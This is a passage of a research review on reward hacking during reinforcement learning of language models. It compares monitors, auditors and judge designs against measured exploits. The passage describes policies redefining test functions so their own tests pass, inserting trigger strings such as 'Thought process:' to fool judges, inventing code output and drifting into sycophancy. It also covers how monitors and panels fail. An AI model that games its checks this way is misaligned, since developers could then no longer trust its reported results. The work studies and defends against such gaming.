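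Honest mistakes can also make code pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this gap is not in itself evidence of hacking, so its monitor also looks for copied test values and hard-coded results. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language-model judge detected clear cases of hacking very well, and that held-out tests added very little. This is evidence against ranking programmatic checks above judges in general, but their judge was looking specifically for cheating, in agents that had not trained against it.

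### Monitors that change the reward

A monitor checks an answer, or the record of how the policy produced it, for signs of hacking. It can be a program, a language model or a probe that reads the policy's activations. When the monitor flags an answer during training, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward, which teaches the policy to avoid flagged answers, or they can screen the answer out of the update, which only stops the policy from learning from it.

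A benchmark from December 2025 compared the two methods. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A function called run_tests checked each solution, but the policy's code could replace the real tests by defining a function with the same name. Before training, the policy tried this in 0.09% of its answers. Without a monitor, the policy discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run. By the end, 79% of the answers passed only the policy's own version of the tests.

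| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (uses the real tests) | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs hacked |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hacking held down, weaker coding | Two of three runs hacked, weaker coding |
| Right 90% of the time, with random errors | 15% hacking on average, one of three runs hacked | (no figure) |

The rewards in this benchmark show how a monitor's errors affect the outcome. Valid code earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty was also 3. Suppose that the monitor catches a share r of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, and that the policy can honestly solve a share s of the problems. The average rewards are

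hacking: 3.5 − 3r

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

A miss raises the reward for hacking and a false positive lowers the reward for honest work, so both errors push the policy towards hacking. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of honest work (f = 0.1), the average reward for a hack is 0.8. The average for honest work is 1.25 if the policy solves 35% of its problems, 0.8 if it solves 20%, and only 0.2 on problems that it can't solve. Raising the penalty to 4 reduces the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below the 0.1 for an honest failure, but it also takes more reward away from honest work that the monitor wrongly flags.

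Screening removes the answers a monitor flags from the training batch, but a hack the monitor misses keeps its full reward of 3.5. If the monitor has removed most of the batch, a few missed hacks can dominate the update, as happened in one run after screening had removed more than half of the answers. False positives do less harm under screening than under a penalty, because an honest answer is only left out of the batch. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening had a solve rate about 2 percentage points higher than those trained with a penalty.

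In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a similar coding task ten times for each setting and trained for twice as long. Penalties from a probe trained on other kinds of data, or from the large language model Qwen3 235B, failed to stop hacking in most runs. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well, even when the real monitors had been more accurate before training. The simulated monitors made random errors, so the policy had no pattern to learn. The successful probe in the earlier benchmark had been trained on examples of the same loophole, and probes trained that way also worked for Wong and colleagues.

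They then varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Small or rare penalties did not prevent hacking. With a very strong penalty, which was twice the reward for a correct answer and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of the runs degenerated into wrong answers. They recommend letting the monitor flag more answers and accepting more false positives. By the formulas above, this helps whenever r rises by more than f.

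Hacking also depends on how hard the problems are. Without a monitor, all runs hacked on a set where the policy could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% did on an easier set where it could initially solve 49%. This is consistent with the formulas, in which a larger s makes honest work more rewarding.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical conversations, the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In short biographies, the reward for adding facts could exceed the penalty for inventing them. With easier questions, a stronger monitor model and a lower flagging threshold, hacking fell by 23.2 percentage points in the first task and 86.2 in the second. The improved probe did nearly as well on the first task but reduced hacking by only 9 points on the second.

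In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a monitor on a more realistic task, repairing software in real repositories. Tests supply the reward, and the monitor searches each agent's commands, network traffic and edits for suspicious patterns, such as looking up the original repair online. The agent receives a penalty for a match. At regular intervals, another agent reviews recent work and adds any new tricks to the monitor's list of patterns. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

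| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the policy without a monitor. But the same monitor imposed the penalties and produced these figures, so any shortcut it doesn't detect counts as an honest pass.

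### Reading exploits from the reward model

These monitors depend on someone knowing roughly what hacking looks like. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model, the Hacker, to search for exploits and another, the Auditor, to recognise them. The work used learned reward models.

The Hacker earns reward for high scores from a frozen reward model and loses some when the Auditor rates its answer as unlikely to be genuine. The Auditor is a small classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, using the reward model's internal activations just before they are turned into a score. It trains on answers that people preferred and on suspicious answers from the Hacker, including old ones so that it can still detect earlier tricks.

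To find suspicious answers without labelling them by hand, the team gives each of the Hacker's answers a suspicion score of (1 − C) × G. G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred answer and a rejected one. C measures how closely the change in activations from the rejected answer to the Hacker's matches the direction of the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the preferred answer scores 0.8, the rejected one 0.5 and the Hacker's 0.95, G is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. With a C of 0.9, the Hacker's answer resembles a real improvement and its suspicion score is only 0.05, but with a C of 0.2 the suspicion score rises to 0.4.

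In the second stage, the team freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy on the reward

R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate and γ, usually 2 or 3, sets the severity. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, genuine answers and exploits had almost the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), but the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first average would keep 79% of its reward and one at the second about 4%.

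| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on exploits | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Held-out code problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor worked better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits, and it kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Almost a fifth of the code answers still gamed the tests. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could also recognise length exploits, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code was not much better than chance. The method requires access to the reward model's activations, which a developer who rents a judge from another company doesn't have. It also can't correct faults in the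 human preferences. The experiments used reward models, so they don't show whether the activations of a judge that writes out its reasons carry the same signal.

### Checks for training and checks for audit

The main objection to all these methods is that any check used in the reward becomes part of what the policy is trained to satisfy, whether it is a unit test, a monitor's penalty or even a frozen Auditor. Beigi and colleagues reply that their Auditor has already faced an opponent trained to fool it, but a longer or stronger training run may produce exploits that opponent missed. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as policies improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

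Another answer is to keep some checks out of the reward. The online essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with a test for whether a trained AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. Suppose 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. Of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones would pass. If developers run the test only after training, discard every model that fails and try another method, a model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train on the test instead, and the model can learn to pass it without otherwise changing, the chance stays at 10%.

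The first strategy is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so developers would need between five and six full training runs on average. It also needs a good test. If 1% of models were aligned and they were only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass would raise the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. A commenter adds that training methods may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less. A response, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, and that some are more useful in training and others in reserve. Reserved checks can also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting a run until it passes or pick the best of many runs, because both practices optimise against the audit, though more slowly than training on it would.

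Researchers already keep some checks out of the reward in their experiments. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) bases the reward on tests with a known leak and uses a strict version only for auditing. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues ran their stronger judge every 20 steps and tracked the gap between its scores and the training judge's. The auditing judge can be inaccurate as long as its bias stays fixed, because a fixed bias shifts all its scores equally and can't make the gap grow. Liu and colleagues' gold judge was also outside the reward but didn't meet this condition. The same exploit fooled both it and the training judge, so their scores rose together. Other kinds of checks avoid that risk, such as audits against hidden answers, the self-internalization gap and the exposure tests that Lyu and colleagues run on a judge before training.

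The most trustworthy checks are often too expensive to run on every answer, which is another reason to reserve them for audits. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a fully reliable check replaced an exploitable verifier on some of the training steps. In the milder cases, where the policy's true performance had stalled, using the reliable check on every tenth step let learning continue, though more slowly. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit. Audits can be much less frequent because they only have to show developers when to stop the run.

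## Which judging errors do harm in training

None of the five defences removes every judging error, so developers have to decide which errors they can accept. If any frequent error spoils a training run, they need a nearly perfect judge. If only errors that the policy can learn to trigger do harm, a mediocre judge may be good enough, and a very accurate one may still be dangerous if the policy can learn to trigger its few errors.

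### The case for an imperfect judge

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the strongest case for tolerating judging errors. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarding each program for the share of three tests it passed, and deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed every test result for that group of answers, turning passes into failures and vice versa. They then used uncorrupted tests on 90 other problems to measure what the model had learned.

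With clean rewards, the policy scored 0.890 late in training. Its average stayed within 1 percentage point of that at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The policy can learn from such rewards because the errors cancel out. Reversing a whole group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If A is an answer's advantage with clean rewards, its average advantage with noise is

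(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

In a group of eight answers with one correct, the correct answer's advantage is normally about 2.5. With p = 0.2, it is 2.5 in four out of five such groups and −2.5 in the fifth, which averages 1.5. The policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At p = 0.5, the average is zero and the policy gets no signal.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses judging errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. With such errors, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by exactly the judge's discrimination. Training improves the policy when discrimination is positive, makes it worse when discrimination is negative, and does neither when it is zero. The theory assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but in the earlier table of 1,000 answers, training cut the judge's discrimination from 0.87 to 0.11.

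Random errors can also do harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers or tests instead of whole groups, a noise rate of 10% lowered performance by 3 to 5 points. One likely reason is that independent errors scramble the ranking within a group. In a group of eight answers with one correct, whole-group reversal at 10% leaves all the verdicts right 90% of the time, whereas independent reversals do so only 43% of the time. Policies also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on school mathematics with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

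Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors are not random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each figure comes from a single run. They do not claim that training is robust to persistent biases, so "good enough" in the paper's title applies mainly to errors that change from one draw to the next.

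Training's tolerance for random judging errors doesn't carry over to best-of-N selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that training averages noisy rewards over a group, while selection picks from the top of the ranking, where the noise matters most. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers are correct and the judge errs at random on 20% of its verdicts. Of 100 answers, it accepts 8 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 31% chance of being correct, however many answers the policy writes. In training, the same judge gives correct answers an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so the share of correct answers can keep growing.

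### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals. Because a program can check the answers perfectly, they could add one chosen kind of error at a time. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps. Accuracy before training was 21% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16% for OLMo3-7B.

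| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
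| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the random errors as delaying learning, but a 13-point shortfall at the end of OLMo3's run matters to a developer with a fixed budget. The systematic false positives did much more damage. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answers and mostly still did the sum. Once the verifier accepted nearly everything, the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and made up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic, and training reinforced this habit.

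The team trained OLMo3 with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run, to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse. The outcome depended on how often the untrained policy used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, mostly bad ones, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear with correct working, and accuracy stalled at about 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer (5.9%) and tended to appear in wrong answers. Its use faded during training, and the policy learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

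The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to these outcomes. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error did it no harm. The original policies did not exploit the "python" error when it worked only half the time, because by then an honest answer was more likely to be accepted. A repeat with a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses.

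### What wrong rejections cost

False negatives rarely teach a policy anything harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo3 to confuse the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject.

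Ordinary checking programs produce a milder version of this problem. *TinyV* (2025) measured false negatives in about 20% of all answers during a mathematics run. Early in training, the program found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while a language model that rechecked the answers found none for 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from 15% of the questions even though it had solved them at least once. These are likely to be hard questions, since the policy answers easy ones correctly several times and the program only has to recognise one of those answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

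False positives do more harm than false negatives, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report code experiments by Rad and colleagues with two verifiers of equal discrimination (0.3). The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a training method based on a related asymmetry. When a language model checks its own answers, its rejections are nearly always right but many of its acceptances are wrong, so the method treats rejected answers as wrong and accepted answers as unlabelled.

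### False positives that nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues chose errors that a policy could trigger on every question, but many errors in real tests are different. Zhang (2026) studied these natural errors in a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems from the Python benchmark that Plesner and colleagues used. Five runs of 400 steps used the original tests for rewards, about three per problem, and five used about a hundred generated tests per problem. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so these errors don't cancel out as random ones do.

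The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, yet the policies were almost equally good on new problems. The policy trained with the better tests led by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, well inside the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. The original tests did reward bad code, and Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the generated tests. But the share of false positives stayed level from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The model already made the same mistakes before training. Two other small models gave similar results on the main measures.

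Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the policy was already making but did not teach it to exploit the tests. A bug that passes three tests on one problem seldom helps on another, so there was probably no general trick to learn. In contrast, "Thought process:" worked as an answer to almost any question. Zhang's claim covers only small models and short runs, and a more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might still find a trick that defeats weak tests in general.

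Errors that a policy can't exploit sometimes do more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct reference answers with the policy's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Errors that arrive together

Another common argument for tolerance is that GRPO compares each answer with its group, so one mistaken verdict among eight should matter little. This assumes that the mistakes within a group are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested the assumption by having Qwen2.5-1.5B write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics questions and checking them with rule-based programs. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.530. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels, eight answers then carry

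8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

independent errors. The correlation was near zero for errors over units but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A policy that writes one answer as a fraction will usually write the others that way too, and a program that misreads the fraction misjudges them all.

Xin argues that a panel would not fix this, because it combines several judges' verdicts on one answer, whereas these errors are correlated across the answers to one question. A second judge that can read fractions would correct some of the mistakes, but the rest would still tend to fall in the same groups, because the answers in a group share a format and a level of difficulty. Xin didn't test a panel or any language-model judge in this analysis, and shared difficulty alone could explain part of the correlation.

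Clustered errors may also do less harm than the figure of 1.70 suggests. If a program rejects all the correct answers in a group, every reward is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that question, true or false. The same is true if a judge accepts every wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues' whole-group reversals were perfectly clustered and did less harm than independent errors at the same rate. A judge is more dangerous when it errs on only some of a group's answers, such as those that contain an exploit, because those answers then gain an advantage over the rest.

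### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues turn exposure into a number that developers can measure before training, the rewards that a pattern should earn per step. With 256 answers per step, two strings might compare as follows:

| String | Share of answers | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |

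A earns more than twice as many rewards as B at the start, so training will probably reinforce A first. A developer who tested only the judge, however, would worry more about B.

Lyu and colleagues took 14 kinds of worthless answer from earlier studies and represented each by one string, such as a lone brace or a false claim of proof. They measured how often seven judges accepted each string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760), so the team planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each string. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that a string's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it. They recorded every exposure, then did 36 main runs of 300 steps, including three without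 planted strings.

Exploits took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first was the pattern with the highest exposure. This first exploit was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and the time to the first exploit was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. By the team's fitted curve, string A would take hold at about step 89, while string B falls below the threshold and might never take hold.

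A judge's false-positive rate on each pattern still helps identify which patterns a policy exploits. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure ranks a pattern that a policy exploited above one that it didn't. Exposure did so 97.4% of the time, the false-positive rate 93.7%, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

The team also recorded predictions for ten further runs. In four of them, they blocked one string by rule, as a developer might after discovering an exploit. Predictions of the next exploit based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, while those based on false-positive rate were wrong in all four. In the two runs where they blocked the previous winner, hacking began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. The other six runs started from policies with two planted strings, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and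 colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions, and exposure was right in all six.

### Why difficulty matters and exploits succeed one another

Exploits took hold only on hard problems, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy ones. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both, but on hard problems an acceptance carried about 2.6 times the advantage, because fewer answers in the group were accepted. Rejected attempts matter too. If a judge accepts a pattern at rate a and all answers at rate q, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

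(a − q) / √( q(1 − q) ).

String A (a = 0.60) has an average advantage of about 0.92 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 22% of answers. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 64%, its average advantage is −0.08. Training discourages the string on easy problems because the judge is more likely to accept an honest attempt.

The same formula explains why a second exploit can replace the first. Once string A fills most of each group, the overall acceptance rate approaches 60% and A gains nothing further. String B, accepted 90% of the time, then has an average advantage of about 0.61 and can take over if the policy still produces it. In one run, a lone brace that the judge accepted 69% of the time took hold at step 40. "Thought process:", which it accepted 86% of the time, followed at step 50 and had replaced the brace by step 300. In another run, the string with the higher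 acceptance rate had already vanished from the policy's answers, so the first exploit stayed. Exposure measured before training therefore predicts the first exploit but not which one the run will end with.

A policy can also be exposed to a judging error often and still not learn to exploit it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, answers containing "let me verify" were always accepted, and 5.9% of the initial answers contained the phrase. This gave about 15 rewards per step, far above Lyu and colleagues' threshold, yet the phrase faded out. Perhaps the policy learned the arithmetic so quickly that honest answers soon earned as much as answers with the phrase.

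Lyu and colleagues' evidence is limited mainly by its small scale and its reliance on planted exploits. They trained one small policy on problems with whole-number answers, and in the main runs the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of the policy. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixtures of sources.

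The audit covers only known patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, a judge released in 2026, accepted each of the 14 strings at most 1.5% of the time, while Qwen3.6-35B, also from 2026, accepted a lone brace on 85% of the problems. A policy might still find another string that Qwen3.8-27B accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) widens the search by generating many answers to test a verifier before training, but warns that finding no false positives among them doesn't rule out others.

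### What is settled and what larger runs could test

The findings of Plesner and colleagues and of Egashira and colleagues are compatible. Random errors mostly slow training down, but an error that a policy can trigger at will may ruin it, even if the error is rare at first. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from 58 studies. A judge therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect, but its accuracy still matters. In one study they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy beyond that helps little. Replacing a standard checking program with the far more accurate xVerify added only 0.8 points.

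Researchers still disagree about whether to minimise false positives or to maximise discrimination. Gupta and Joshi list Plesner and colleagues among those who favour avoiding false positives, but Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their experiment can't decide the question. When the errors cover a whole group, swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

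Some evidence about larger models comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). It used the rule-finding puzzles mentioned earlier, in which a weak verifier accepts a plain list of the labelled examples. The researchers added a stricter check that renames the examples, so a real rule still passes but a list fails. Training with the weak verifier taught a policy to write lists, and training with the stricter check did not. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, wrote no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the puzzles, which fits the finding that exploits bring the most benefit on hard problems. But the researchers could see only GPT-5-mini's outputs, so they can't tell how it learned to write lists.

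Direct tests at scale are still missing. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and none trains agents on long tasks. A better test would train a large policy, with no planted exploits, against a judge of open-ended answers. Researchers would look for exploits among the policy's own accepted answers, record the exposure of each, and measure it again as the policy changes. The runs would need to last well over 1,000 steps, since exploits can appear late, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They would also need different batch sizes. Every run by Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step, so it is unclear whether an exploit becomes established after a certain number of rewards or once it earns a certain share of them.

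## Whether the judge works out its own answer first

Each defence is based on an assumption about why judges accept wrong answers. Developers who use a larger judge assume that a smaller one lacks ability, and developers who use a panel assume that other models will catch what one model misses. Zhou instead proposes that judges accept wrong answers because they see the policy's answer when they decide. A plausible answer then makes the judge more likely to accept it, even if the judge could have solved the problem correctly by itself.

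Psychologists call this kind of pull anchoring. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related problem in judges that see earlier scores. If anchoring is the main cause, a cheap judge that has to produce its own answer first should do better than an expensive one that doesn't.

### An audit with a hidden correct answer

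Zhou compared these explanations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, by training Qwen3 models with DPO on their own verdicts. A program then checked the models' final answers to separate questions against the correct answers, which never appeared in a prompt or affected the training.

Over three repetitions with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the accuracy of the policy's answers stayed near 0.20. Accuracy was low because Zhou had the policy reply in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it works them out as a judge, so it could have recognised most of the errors it accepted.

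The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the two kinds of judging error. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. By the earlier formula for the acceptance rate, the judge passes a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything (f = 1 and m = 0), so it can't exceed 1 − a. In Zhou's runs, the gap grew from 0.52 to 0.74, close to the ceiling of 0.80. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, the gap can't exceed 0.05, so this kind of inflation is mainly a risk when training on questions the policy usually gets wrong.

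A small gap doesn't prove that a judge is sound, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. With a = 0.2, a judge that rejects every correct answer and accepts a quarter of the wrong ones has a gap of 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. An audit therefore has to report both error rates and the gap.

Zhou also ran a control that selected the preferred answers for training by true correctness instead of the judge's verdict. The inflation disappeared, which suggests that the judge's reward caused it, not the training algorithm. Accuracy didn't improve in the control either, so the experiment can show whether a reward becomes misleading, but not whether a better judge would produce a better policy.

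### A larger judge or more judges

Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with four sizes of model, using 128 audit questions and three repetitions for each.

| Policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 |
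| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 |

The gap was large at every size. The policy and the judge grew together in these runs, but using a larger judge with a smaller policy didn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers that a smaller model had learned to write. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges showed less of another bias but still had it. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from much stronger MiniMax models.

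Good evidence supports using a judge from another model family when nobody trains against that judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked another family's. Models that solved more problems accepted more of their own family's errors, but slightly fewer of other families' errors.

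Zhou's results suggest that training erodes this advantage. A Qwen policy trained against a Llama judge ended with a gap of 0.40, which is smaller than with self-judging but still large. Zhou also had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families grade the answers of the policy that had trained against itself. In one repetition, the three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and the panel's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.09. Over three repetitions, they unanimously accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

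Correlated errors explain only a small part of this failure. In the repetition with the 55% figure, judges with the same error rates but independent errors would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Most of the harm came from each judge's high false-positive rate, and even the strictest judge accepted 57%. Training had raised these rates together. Of the 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 were to questions on which none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

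Using the panel as the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73% during training, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as one panel member, so it isn't a fully independent check, but the result doesn't suggest that the policy had learned tricks specific to the three judges.

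Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose that each answer has some level of plausibility, s, and that judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s), which rises with s. If the judges otherwise decide independently, all three accept with probability

q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s).

If three judges each independently accept a wrong answer half the time, all three accept it 12.5% of the time. If training makes the answer plausible enough for each judge to accept it 95% of the time, that figure rises to 86%. Majority and weighted votes also become nearly certain to accept the answer as each judge's probability of accepting it approaches 1. A panel measured before training can therefore look much safer than it will be later.

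The argument holds only if every judge responds to the same plausibility and the policy can raise it almost without limit. A panel member that tests something else, such as whether a program runs, doesn't meet the first condition. Judges from different families can also continue to disagree where plausibility has no strong effect.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same weakness as a limit on what more checking can achieve. Suppose every verifier in a family always accepts the same 10% of a policy's errors and accepts each of the rest with a probability of 0.2. One verifier lets through 28% of all errors and three in a row let through 10.7%, but adding more can never bring the figure below 10%. The paper concludes that developers must measure a verifier on the policy's own errors, because a verifier can catch random errors well and still miss the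 ones its policy tends to make.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge told to check the problem for itself can still be anchored. Zhou's ordinary prompt already included this instruction. A stricter version told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Commit-first judging makes the instruction a requirement. The judge can see the policy's answer, but must write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and it accepts the policy's answer only if they match. Blind solving hides the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after self-play.

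| Way of judging | Wrong answers accepted | Audit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 89% | 128 |
| Told to recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first | 1.2% | 128 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The commit-first figure corresponds to about one mistake, so its exact value means little. The evidence for blind solving is firmer because it covers the whole test set, where blind solving also accepted 97% of the correct answers. If 20% of the answers being judged are correct, about 95% of those accepted by blind solving are correct, compared with about 21% for the ordinary judge and 20% for accepting everything. Commit-first judging also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91.

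Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward. In three repetitions, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the 95% interval for the rate at which it accepts wrong answers has an upper limit of 1%. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had with true rewards.

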